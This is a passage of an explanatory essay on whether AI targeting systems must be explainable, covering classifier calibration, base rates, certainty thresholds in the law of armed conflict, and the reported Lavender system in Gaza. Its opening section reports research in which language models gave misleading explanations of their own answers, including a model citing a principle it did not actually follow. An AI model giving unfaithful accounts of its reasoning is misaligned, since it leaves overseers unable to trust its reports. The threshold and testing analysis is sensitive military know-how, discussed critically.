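Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They showed five other models an answer from the model under test, with or without its explanation, and had them predict that model's answer to a slightly different question. They then measured how much of the possible improvement in accuracy the explanation produced. If it raised accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, it produced 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30 per cent.

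Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations delivered between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible improvement in observers' predictions, so they were informative but far from complete. But 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures, which would have sounded reasonable to anyone who saw only that answer. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

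Researchers disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues think models do, because models explained their own answers more usefully than other models did, including stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found that each predicted the other as accurately as it predicted itself. The studies used different tasks, and Mayne and colleagues included much larger models, so both results could be right.

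*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between whether a model's answer was correct and whether its explanation was faithful. However, the explanation of the final answer tended to be less faithful when the model was less certain (correlations of 0.33 to 0.80). If the same held in targeting, the written reasons would be least reliable in borderline cases, where an officer would most want them.

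Questioning the model after a strike would not solve the problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model given the same input again can produce different answers and explanations. Investigators should therefore preserve the original reasoning text and treat anything the model writes later as a new output to be tested. Developers have since released stronger models than the ones tested, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear improvement with size among commercial models, so greater capability may not be enough.

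### People also reconstruct their reasons

A defender of these systems might object that people do the same. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when giving their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

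Soldiers are unlikely to be an exception. Kwik and Van Engers note that soldiers often have to judge intuitively whether an approaching civilian is a threat. Zurek and colleagues imagine a commander who attacks a hotel where the enemy's high command is meeting. The commander probably could not say how much each additional dead adjutant or injured waiter weighed in the decision. The law requires the commander only to state what advantage and harm seemed likely before the attack, and to argue that the balance was reasonable.

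The objection is largely right about causes. An officer's description of a split-second judgement may be no more faithful than a language model's explanation. Software even has an advantage, because an engineer can run the lorry's image through the classifier a thousand times with different loads. Nobody can return an officer to the same moment with the same memories and change one detail.

But as well as asking officers what caused their judgements, investigators ask what they knew, whether they looked at the road, and what they would have done if they had noticed the pipes. They can press the officers on any answer that other evidence contradicts. The munition's classifier cannot answer such questions. A language model can, but its answer may be a guess about a decision it does not remember.

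People also understand the concepts that the law uses. An officer knows that a launcher in a museum is not a target and that soldiers who surrender are protected, even if nobody has listed those cases. The classifier has only a category that it applies to images, and it might give the museum piece a score of 0.99. The hybrid includes a number called "incidental harm", but its meaning depends on the people who defined and rated it. Language models are a harder case, because they can discuss surrender and proportionality sensibly. GPT-5.2's answers about the car show that a model can state a principle without following it, though people do that too.

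An officer who saw a lorry loaded with timber would hold fire because it was a civilian vehicle, and that reason would also justify the decision. The munition would spare the same lorry only because the lorry scored below 0.90.

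## How sure the system had to be

The munition attacked the lorry at a classifier score of 0.93 and would have flown on at 0.89. The true chance that the vehicle was a rocket launcher could have been far lower than the 93 per cent most people would infer from that score. That chance depends on how the classifier produces its scores and on what else was driving along that road.

### Why 0.93 need not mean 93 per cent

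A neural network computes a raw number for each category it can assign. A standard formula called *softmax* then turns these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If there are two categories, with raw numbers *a* and *b*, the score for the first is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*), where e is about 2.718.

Suppose the lorry's raw numbers were 2.6 for "launcher" and 0 for "other vehicle". The formula gives "launcher" a score of 0.93. Doubling both numbers would raise the score to 0.99 without changing the network's choice. The formula doesn't take into account how often the network is right.

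Training tends to inflate the scores. Each training image adds a penalty that shrinks as the score for the correct label approaches 1. Once the network labels nearly all of those images correctly, training can keep reducing the penalty just by making the raw outputs behind the scores larger. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell University found that many modern image classifiers were overconfident for reasons like this, while a much smaller network from the 1990s was not.

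The scores for the network's existing categories also have to add up to 1. Even if no training image showed a lorry loaded with pipes, the formula divides the whole score for such a lorry between "launcher" and "other vehicle", leaving nothing for "unfamiliar".

### Measuring calibration

*Calibration* is the agreement between confidence scores and how often the system is right. To measure it, engineers run the classifier on labelled images that it did not see in training, group the results by score, and compare each group's average score with the share that were correct. Here are some invented results for 1,000 vehicles that the software labelled as launchers:

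| Score | Vehicles | Average score | Really launchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 200 | 0.60 | 55% | 0.05 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 300 | 0.80 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 500 | 0.96 | 84% | 0.12 |

The usual summary, *expected calibration error*, is the average gap, weighted by the number of vehicles in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.10.

For a weapon, the error in the last row matters much more than the average error. If the munition attacks everything scored 0.90 or higher, 80 of 500 attacks would be mistakes, compared with about 20 expected from the scores. Another classifier could have the same average error, but only at scores too low for the munition to attack.

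Small samples also make these scores hard to check. If 45 of 50 test vehicles scoring around 0.90 are launchers, the true share of launchers at that score could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 per cent.

Guo and colleagues recommended a simple correction called *temperature scaling*, which divides all the raw numbers by one constant, chosen to make the scores match the test results. With a constant of 2, the lorry's raw number falls from 2.6 to 1.3 and its score from 0.93 to 0.79. Scaling doesn't change how the vehicles rank by score, so the software is no better at telling lorries from launchers. But if the threshold had stayed at 0.90, the munition would not have attacked the lorry.

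Good calibration alone is not enough. If 2 per cent of the vehicles on a road are launchers, software that gives every vehicle a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish the launchers from the other vehicles.

### Unfamiliar conditions

A correction that works on the test images may fail elsewhere. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues distorted images by increasing amounts and tested several ways of estimating a classifier's uncertainty. Calibration generally got worse as the distortion increased, and methods that were well calibrated on the original images were often poorly calibrated on the distorted ones. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked best. In 2021 Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that some newer designs were better calibrated and handled changed images better, so the earlier results may overstate the problem in current models.

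Recent work on military vehicles shows how much conditions can change. To stay calibrated, Shaya's radar network would have needed to lower its average score from about 0.97 in familiar landscapes to about 0.23 in new ones. In the TNO study, a single correction would have suited all three Ukrainian videos only if the uncorrected scores had dropped on the hardest one.

Calibration failures are hard to detect in combat because someone has to establish what each object really was. The strike may destroy the evidence, and nobody identifies the vehicles that the munition passes over.

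People's certainty goes unchecked for the same reason. In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, the law professor Adil Haque cites an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 airstrikes by the US-led coalition in northern Iraq. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, over 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of the dead had been near a real target, but many of the strikes seem to have relied on flawed or outdated intelligence.

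### How many of the targets are real

Even when every vehicle looks just as it did in testing, scores can mislead for the same reason as the launcher outline on a busy road: the mix of vehicles is different. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other vehicles. It examines 1,000 vehicles in each of two places:

| | 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles | 200 launchers among 1,000 vehicles |
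|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 19 | 190 |
| Other vehicles flagged | About 20 | 16 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are not launchers | About half | About 8% |

The detector is equally good in both places, but the first has 980 other vehicles it could wrongly flag and only 20 launchers. For nine out of ten of its flags there to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about two of the 980, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly a tenth of what it is now.

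In general, the odds that a flagged vehicle is a launcher equal the odds before anyone looked multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which here is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. At the first location, the odds start at 1 to 49 and end at 47.5 to 49, slightly worse than even. At the second, they start at 1 to 4 and end at nearly 12 to 1.

The meaning of a confidence score shifts in the same way. Suppose the engineers calibrated the munition on images of which half showed launchers, so that a score of 0.90 correctly meant odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle was a launcher. On a road with 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 49, a probability of about 16 per cent. With 200 launchers among the 1,000, the probability is about 69 per cent. Even if the engineers had tested the munition properly, most vehicles scoring 0.90 on the first road would be civilian.

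Odds also help explain a human targeting mistake that Haque describes. In September 2015 coalition aircraft bombed two homes in Mosul and killed four members of the Razzo family. Drones had filmed the homes for 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed unarmed men opening a gate for cars, which the coalition thought was consistent with a building used by the Islamic State. Haque objects that it was equally consistent with a family home. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a strength of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

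A single accuracy figure can hide the mistakes that matter most. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, illustrates this in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) with an imaginary drone that recognises armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for one. If it met 20 armoured vehicles and 50 buses, it would attack about 20 of the vehicles and five of the buses. Trumbull suggests flying it at night and keeping it 500 feet from schools, where the buses are parked. If that left two buses within reach, the expected number of buses hit would fall from five to 0.2 without any change to the software. The buses would also probably be empty at night, so hitting one would do less harm.

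### A simple rule for the threshold

Suppose a correct strike is worth *B*, a mistaken one costs *H*, and holding fire counts as zero. If *p* is the true probability that the object is a launcher, the expected value of striking is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. Striking is better than holding fire when this is above zero:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

*p*(*B* + *H*) > *H*

*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

If a mistake is nine times as bad as a success is good, then *H* = 9*B* and the threshold is 0.9. If the two matter equally, the threshold is 0.5, and if a mistake is 99 times as bad, it is 0.99.

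The rule can also be used to work out the value judgement that a threshold implies. Someone who sets a threshold of 0.90, and treats the score as a probability, acts as if destroying one civilian lorry were nine times as bad as destroying one launcher is good. Choosing the threshold commits an officer to that ratio, though few would be willing to write it down.

In the base-rate example, a flagged vehicle has a 49 per cent chance of being a launcher at the first location and a 92 per cent chance at the second. With *H* = 9*B*, the rule permits attacks only at the second location.

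Several of the rule's assumptions are doubtful. One is that the munition has only two options, when it could often keep circling and look again. If *B* = 1, *H* = 9 and the true probability is 0.93, striking now has an expected value of 0.93 − (0.07 × 9) = 0.30. If a second look would settle whether the vehicle is a launcher, but give a launcher a 20 per cent chance of escaping, looking again has an expected value of 0.93 × 0.8, or about 0.74. The munition should therefore wait, even though the probability is above the threshold.

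Assigning holding fire a value of zero is reasonable only if *B* already includes the harm that the launcher would have gone on to do. Counting that harm against the decision to hold fire as well would count it twice. If this second count adds 9*B*, the threshold drops from 0.90 to 9/19, or about 0.47, and the munition may attack vehicles that are probably civilian.

A strike on a real target can also kill bystanders. If the expected harm to them is *C* whether or not the target is real, the threshold becomes (*H* + *C*)/(*B* + *H*). With *H* = 9*B* and *C* equal to half of *B*, it rises to 0.95. Once *C* is as large as *B*, the threshold reaches 1, so no degree of certainty is enough.

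### May civilian deaths be traded this way?

The rule measures the value of destroying a launcher and the harm of killing a lorry driver in the same units, so it can permit an attack despite almost any doubt if the target is valuable enough. If *B* = 9*H*, the threshold is 0.1, and the rule permits an attack on a vehicle that is 90 per cent likely to be civilian.

In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) makes a similar objection to what he calls the "Balancing Approach", in which the required certainty simply varies with what is at stake on each side. He argues that in many situations this approach would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are almost certainly civilians. Haque thinks it wrongly ignores that killing is worse than letting die, and that killing civilians intentionally is worse than killing them as a side effect.

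However large a defender of the rule made *H*, a large enough *B* would outweigh it. The proportionality rule does permit some expected civilian deaths in exchange for military advantage, but it covers people near a lawful target. The lorry driver was in the vehicle the munition aimed at, and an attacker may not lawfully target a civilian vehicle on the grounds that destroying it might be worth the risk.

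The formula is easier to defend if it is combined with a fixed minimum. People would first set a level of certainty below which the munition never attacks, however valuable the target is, and use *H*/(*B* + *H*) only to decide how much more certainty to require.

### What the law requires

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt", and has a similar rule for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. It does not define how much doubt counts. Sari's survey found quite different answers:

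| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Seek more information even if there is only "slight doubt" |
| United Kingdom | Give the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" |
| Norway | Attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" |
| United States | An honest belief, held in good faith and based on more than "mere speculation" |

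Critics have widely rejected the ICRC commentary's standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. But as worded, the standard requires an attacker who has slight doubt to find out more, while the national standards mostly concern when an attack may go ahead. A commander could follow both by checking again whenever there is slight doubt and then attacking if reasonably certain. The ICRC's later guidance, from 2009, is also more flexible, referring to the certainty that attackers can reasonably achieve given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do.

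The British standard is looser than the word "substantial" suggests, since the rule of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. The American standard is low, but under the US manual, being a man of military age is not enough by itself to make someone a target. American policy has sometimes been much stricter than the law, as in 2013, when the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

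National positions also change. Haque earlier placed Spain among the states for which any doubt rules out an attack, and grouped France with Britain, but Sari relies on newer Spanish and French manuals. Haque also criticised an older edition of the US manual for omitting the duty to verify targets, which the July 2023 edition covers.

Only Norway's standard translates readily into a number, since "more likely than not" means above 50 per cent. In the place with 20 launchers, a flagged vehicle has a 49 per cent chance of being a launcher and would just fail the standard. In the place with 200, the chance is 92 per cent, which would pass easily and might also count as reasonable certainty, though opinions would differ. All these standards apply to an attacker's assessment of everything known about the target. A classifier's score is only one piece of that information, so a score of 0.93 cannot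 meet any of them by itself.

### Fixed or varying?

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against any fixed level of certainty. Both are military lawyers by background, and their case rests largely on what states do. Armed forces have always attacked some targets despite doubt, and their manuals generally leave the decision to case-by-case judgment. The law of targeting also balances military need against humanitarian harm, most obviously in the proportionality rule. It would therefore be odd to demand the same certainty for a command post in the middle of a battle as for a low-ranking fighter far from one.

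They express the balance as an inequality. An attack is lawful when the value of the desired effect, multiplied by the chance of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the chance of causing that. They then break the chances down:

- The chance of the desired effect is the chance that the identification is correct, times the chance that the strike destroys its target, times a factor for how far the destruction produces the effect the commander wants.
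- The chance of unintended harm is the chance that the identification is wrong, times the chance that the strike destroys what it hits.

If the strike always destroys what it hits and the last factor is 1, this reduces to *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*). With *H* = 9*B*, the threshold is then 0.9. If the enemy has spare launchers, so that destroying one achieves only half of what the commander wants, the threshold rises to 9/(0.5 + 9), or about 0.95.

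Schmitt and Schauss insist that nobody should apply the inequality mechanically, because commanders cannot put exact numbers on its terms. This advice is sensible for an officer but hard to follow with an autonomous weapon. As Sari notes, people set the required level of certainty before launch, and for a learned classifier that means entering a number. An officer who sees a school bus come round the corner can demand more certainty at once, while the munition keeps its launch threshold unless its designers have given it other settings for other conditions.

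Haque proposes a minimum level of certainty, above which the required level can vary. Soldiers must reasonably believe that the person they are attacking is a combatant. In a later book, he takes this to mean that the evidence for the belief must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and must be substantial enough to justify forming a belief at all. The second condition applies fairly well to classifiers. If a classifier gives "launcher" a score of 0.93 for a kind of vehicle it was never tested on, the score favours "launcher" but may be too weak a basis for believing anything.

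Above the minimum, the required certainty depends on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do, with extra weight given to killing because it is worse than letting die. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, the soldier need only be reasonably confident, and if they seem about to attack many more, a reasonable belief is enough. Haque would also require soldiers to accept whatever risk is needed to reach the required certainty, or else hold their fire. A munition has no life to lose, so it seems that it should take a closer look when doing so endangers only itself.

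Schmitt and Schauss think this imports moral philosophy into the law, and that plain balancing better reflects what states have accepted. Their description of current law is fair, but it does not answer the objection that balancing can justify attacking someone who is probably a civilian. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) makes a different criticism. It keeps a minimum but bases it on the balance of evidence instead of on belief. It also argues that giving extra weight, above that minimum, to the difference between killing and letting die counts the same consideration twice. A standard based on evidence suits autonomous weapons better, since nobody held any belief about the lorry before the munition hit it.

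The law professor Geoffrey Corn proposes a position between these, with several tiers of certainty borrowed from American law on police searches. Under his proposal, attacking military equipment in a conventional battle requires only reasonable suspicion, attacking objects normally used by civilians requires more, and attacking unusual targets away from active fighting requires something like clear and convincing proof. Tiers would be fairly easy to program. A munition could, for example, have one threshold for open country and a higher one near a public road.

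The case for a minimum seems stronger for autonomous weapons than for soldiers. A soldier with a vague standard may still notice that something is wrong, but a weapon with a low threshold will attack everything that passes it. The minimum should apply to the probability in the place where the munition is searching. A minimum score of 0.90 would have given little protection on the road where a score of 0.90 meant a probability of 16 per cent.

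### Lavender

The best-known public dispute about a targeting system's certainty concerns Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. Citing six Israeli intelligence officers, Abraham (2024) reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that it rated people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that the army approved its wide use after staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct.

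The army's officers therefore knew that about one marking in ten was wrong. Some of the people marked had only a loose connection to militant groups, or none, according to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. That check could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man. Another officer, whom Common Dreams quotes, defended the practice by saying that checking junior suspects was not worth the time and staff. In the terms of the threshold rule, he was saying that a second look took more resources than it saved, but the people in the house bore the consequences of skipping it.

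The cut-off apparently changed. One officer told Abraham that the list reached 37,000 people at its peak, but that its length kept changing depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the system also marked police officers and civil defence workers.

A moving cut-off makes the 90 per cent figure hard to interpret. Suppose 90 per cent of the 10,000 people on a list are correctly identified, and the army lowers the cut-off to add 10,000 more, of whom 60 per cent are correctly identified. The longer list is 75 per cent correct overall, but someone near the bottom of it has less than a 60 per cent chance of being correctly identified. The threshold rule applies to that person's own probability, so even a true average of 90 per cent would not show that each strike met a 90 per cent standard.

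What counted as "correct" also matters. The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) regards any member of an organised armed group as a lawful target, whereas the ICRC would include only members with a continuous combat function. A clerk in Hamas's military wing could therefore be a correct result under the IDF's definition but an error under the ICRC's. Even a correctly identified militant may not be in the building when it is hit. If a person is 90 per cent likely to be a militant and 70 per cent likely to be at home, the chance that a strike on his house hits a militant is only 63 per cent. Abraham's sources said that the army usually attacked such people at home, at night, with their families present, so even a correct identification could lead to many civilian deaths.

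The IDF denies much of this. It says it has no artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and that the supposed system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It says its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and that it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike separately. It also denies having had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Its response contains no error rate, either for the database or for targets that analysts have checked.

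*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test the reported claims without access to the army's systems. Critics have nonetheless drawn strong conclusions. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violates the law of war. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that artificial intelligence made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

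The two accounts differ on whether anyone relied on a rating, but an error rate matters in either case. If analysts did check every target independently, much more than 90 per cent of the targets on their final list should have been correct, and the army could have checked a sample to find out.

### What an account must state about certainty

For the lorry, the account would need to include:

1. **The number.** It should give the lorry's score of 0.93, the threshold of 0.90 and the best estimate of the true probability on that road. It should also state whether the munition needed one high-scoring video frame or many. A lorry with a 1 per cent chance of passing on each of 100 independent looks has a 63 per cent chance of passing at least once. Successive frames are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a single lucky frame is still weak evidence.
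2. **What it measures.** The score concerned only whether the vehicle looked like a launcher, and the account should make that clear.
3. **Who set it.** An engineer may have left 0.90 as a default, or a commander may have chosen it for this mission. Whoever did so should be able to say how much worse they took a mistake to be than a missed launcher.
4. **On what tests.** The account should give the number of vehicles near the threshold, the share that were launchers, and how closely the images resembled that farmland at that time of day. It should also report errors separately for the civilian vehicles likely to be there.
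5. **Whether it changed.** If someone lowered the threshold from 0.95 the week before, the account should record who did it and why, and whether anyone repeated the tests. The lorry would have survived at 0.95. A change to the definition of a target belongs here too, since it can add as many people to a list as a lower threshold does.

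## Whether a reliable weapon needs to be explainable

If tests had shown that the munition hit the wrong vehicle only once in ten thousand strikes, few commanders would have asked how its classifier scored a lorry. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether commanders would need to ask.

### The case for requiring explanations

Scott Sullivan argues in the 2024 Lieber Institute article that commanders do need to know. The argument has roughly these steps:

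1. The law requires commanders to use reasonable judgement when they distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh civilian harm and take precautions.
2. Commanders cannot reasonably judge a system's output if they do not know what it is based on.
3. Opaque systems conceal that basis, even from their designers.
4. Relying on opaque systems therefore undermines compliance with the law.
5. Explainable systems would give commanders the understanding they lack, so armed forces should make explainability a priority again.

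Sullivan accepts that AI may generally tell military targets from civilians more accurately than people do, and certainly faster, but objects that the law's standards were written for human judgement. Canada, for example, expects commanders to have an "honest and reasonable expectation" that an attack will contribute to their aims, and Germany has stated that military advantage allows "no abstract calculations". A commander who receives only an answer, without the reasons for it, has no way to apply such standards to it.

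An autonomous weapon gives the commander no output to examine before the strike, so the commander can judge only whether to launch. Test results might be enough for that decision. The law also seems to allow some delegation. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023), states seem to agree that people may, within limits, use autonomous functions to support and even implement parts of the judgements the law requires.

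### Wood's objections

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood thinks people overrate explainability in war. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he calls it a virtue in design that matters mainly to engineers and troubleshooters, and much less to the people who deploy a weapon.

Wood disputes the premise that the basis of the output is hidden, since most autonomous weapons now in use contain little or no AI. For example, nothing important about a missile that homes in on radar emissions is hidden from its user. Wood also disputes the inference that an opaque weapon is unlawful. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a US competition, AI pilots reliably outperformed people in several areas of close air combat. Their software was almost certainly opaque, but a fighter jet in a dogfight is unlikely to attack a civilian by mistake.

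This is a fair description of most existing weapons, but it does not apply to a munition that searches farmland using a learned classifier. The ICRC also sees a trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, armed forces use autonomous weapons. If that continues, the easy cases will make up a smaller share of the total.

Wood's most important objection is to the premise that commanders cannot judge an output without knowing its basis. Wood thinks soldiers who can predict when a weapon will work and when it will fail can use it responsibly without knowing why. Wood compares opaque systems to combat dogs. A handler cannot read a dog's mind, but after long training together can usually predict what it will do. An animal psychologist might know more about why dogs behave as they do and still predict this dog less well. Wood therefore wants opaque systems to have dedicated "handlers"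 who train with them from early on.

The comparison with a dog shows that a handler can predict behaviour without being able to explain it. It suits a reusable drone better than a loitering munition, which destroys itself in its first strike. Experience with other copies of the munition carries over because they run the same software, but much of that experience has to come from tests. A dog's handler is also usually close enough to call it back.

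Wood also objects to the claim that explanations would give commanders what they lack. Nobody can read the explanations of a weapon that flies unsupervised, so Wood says they have "zero value during deployments". Before launch, nobody knows the exact angles, temperatures and lighting the weapon will encounter. A list of everything that might affect its choices would be too long to use, and a shorter one would leave out something important.

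When a person does supervise the weapon, a poor explanation can mislead them and a full one can take too long to read. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heat maps of the same dog photograph look almost identical, although one supposedly shows the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute. Wood also worries that explainability could become a "check box" that lets armies deploy systems without properly trained handlers. When the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the cause was poor teamwork between people and machines. Wood doubts that a more explainable combat system would have prevented the shootdown.

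"Zero value" seems too strong. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggests programming a weapon to attack only if its own explanation meets set criteria. The munition might hold fire, for instance, whenever the road contributed more to the score than the vehicle did. The rule would work only if the explanation were faithful, and it would not have saved the lorry if the pipes raised its score. But a commander does not need a complete list before launch. Someone who knew only that the classifier responded strongly to warm parallel tubes might well have thought of pipes.

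Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith, set cautious targeting parameters and do not let the software keep learning in the field. Without those assumptions, predictability offers civilians much less protection. For example, a weapon that attacks every lorry is predictable, but it is still unlawful to use on a public road.

### Trusting tools that nobody understands

Wood's position fits a broader argument about tools. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain, and this was justified because they had good evidence that it worked. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue that accuracy can matter more than explanation in medical AI. Applied to weapons, the argument is that testing can provide evidence of reliable performance and that this evidence justifies trust, so an explanation is useful but not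 necessary. Armies also already trust soldiers whose explanations of their own split-second decisions may be wrong.

Understanding how a weapon chooses its targets is no substitute for testing it. A rule to attack vehicles carrying hot tubes is easy to understand, but a weapon following it would still destroy many lorries carrying pipes.

Reliability depends on the conditions. A standard engineering definition, which Kwik and Van Engers quote, is the probability that a product performs satisfactorily "under specified operating conditions". Testing a weapon for all the conditions of a war takes many trials. To be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a mistake, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. To have the same confidence for each of ten kinds of terrain, they need about 3,000. The trials must also resemble the war, so testers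 may have to predict its conditions before it starts.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, raise this kind of doubt about the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose targeting software reportedly learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Played as film, the frames would last between about four and nine hours, which they suggest may be too little. Running time is a crude measure, since the developers probably chose the frames with care, and the variety of scenes matters more. But their question is a good one, and a large number of frames does not show that the training was sufficient.

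Doctors can also check how their patients fared, which is much easier than checking the results of a strike, and they don't have an enemy trying to fool their tools.

### Kwik and Van Engers's middle position

Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers find nothing in the law of armed conflict that prohibits opaque software as such, but they see an indirect difficulty. The proportionality rule concerns harm that "may be expected" and advantage that is "anticipated", so it presupposes that attackers can foresee roughly what a weapon will do. In a review before adoption, they would treat a weapon as insufficiently controllable if there were more than a remote possibility that it would behave unforeseeably. After a violation, the state also has to find the cause to prevent another.

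They do not expect perfection, since no weapon has ever been completely accurate and one malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. They conclude only that "an argument could be made" that no state could lawfully use fully opaque systems. This covers only fully opaque systems, and opacity comes in degrees. A strong black box reveals nothing about how it works, while a weak one allows at least a rough ranking of what influenced its output. The munition's classifier is probably a weak one, because engineers can mask parts of an image and compare the scores.

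Like Wood, they do not think a commander in the field needs to trace an algorithm. They think a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in that situation is enough, but that developers need interpretable software to provide this understanding. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft. One of the main causes was that the developers had paid too little attention to finding the system's weaknesses, so the operators did not know about weaknesses they might have been able to work around.

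*Performance or Explainability?* (2023), also by Kwik and van Engers, turns this position into a guideline. The law sets separate minimums for performance and explainability, and a system that falls short of either is unacceptable. Among systems that meet both, performance takes priority. The Asser Institute (2024), a research centre for international law in The Hague, explains that lower performance means more mistakes, while lower explainability makes it harder to hold users legally accountable for them.

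The guideline is qualitative, so two reviewers could both accept it and still choose different weapons. Judging by their earlier article, a plausible minimum for *X* is that commanders can foresee what will trigger the weapon where they plan to use it, and that investigators can find the cause of a mistake. A learned classifier would find this standard hard to meet near a busy road.

### One error in a hundred, or three

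Suppose an armed force must choose between an opaque munition and an explainable one. In tests, the opaque munition hits the wrong vehicle in 1 per cent of strikes and the explainable one in 3 per cent. Over 1,000 strikes, that is 10 mistakes against 30.

The argument from reliability favours the opaque munition, and so does the guideline if that munition meets the minimum for explainability. Wood would probably agree, provided that its handlers could predict when it would fail. Sullivan's argument, read strictly, rules out the opaque munition. That is hard to accept if the two munitions don't differ in any other way, because it means 20 more attacks on civilians so that the commander can understand the munition.

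But other things may well differ. The 3 per cent figure comes from tests in which nobody acted on the explanations. If they showed that 20 of the 30 mistakes involved pipes warmed by the midday sun, a commander could launch only at night and cut the number to about 10. Engineers could also correct the fault. Wood, who values explanations for troubleshooting, would not object to that. More training might improve the opaque munition too, but its engineers would know less about what to change.

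An average can also conceal where the mistakes happen. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 test strikes were in open farmland and 100 were near villages, with these results:

| | Error rate in farmland | Error rate near villages | Mistakes in the tests | Mistakes if half of 1,000 strikes are near villages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 0.11% | 9% | 10 | About 46 |
| Explainable | 3% | 3% | 30 | 30 |

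The opaque munition is safer overall only while fewer than about a third of the strikes are near villages. An army that knew this could use the opaque munition in farmland and the explainable one near villages, which would have reduced the mistakes in the tests to about four. To do so, it would need separate test results for each kind of terrain, but no explanation of either classifier. However, someone has to think of which categories to test, and lorries loaded with pipes are a much less obvious category than villages. Salmanowitz makes the related point that explanations do not improve a weapon's ability to tell civilians from combatants, but help people see the limits of that ability.

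The mistakes might instead fall on one group of people. Say 20,000 people live in the area, of whom 1,000 are herders who carry tent poles on their trucks, and each mistake hits one person. If all 10 of the opaque munition's mistakes hit herders, each herder has a 1 in 100 chance of being hit. If the explainable munition's 30 mistakes are spread evenly across the population, each herder's chance is about 1 in 670. The opaque munition is then safer for the population as a whole but nearly seven times as dangerous for herders.

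Someone who cares only about the total would still choose the opaque weapon, but that choice is much harder to justify to the herders. The pattern also matters legally once the commander knows about it, because a truck carrying poles is then an obvious case of doubt. The commander would have to keep the munition away from the herders' routes or arrange another check. Nobody will take these precautions if the pattern hasn't been noticed.

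The difference between 1 and 3 per cent may mean very little if conditions change. In new landscapes, the accuracy of Shaya's radar network fell by many times the gap between the two munitions. An explainable system can fail just as badly, but a commander who knows that a network relies on the ground around a vehicle has a reason not to use the network somewhere new.

Shaya's experiments, which revealed the problem, were both testing and explanation. To know where a classifier will stay reliable, engineers have to learn something about what it responds to, so they can't fully separate proving that a weapon works from understanding it.

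### Does explainability cost accuracy?

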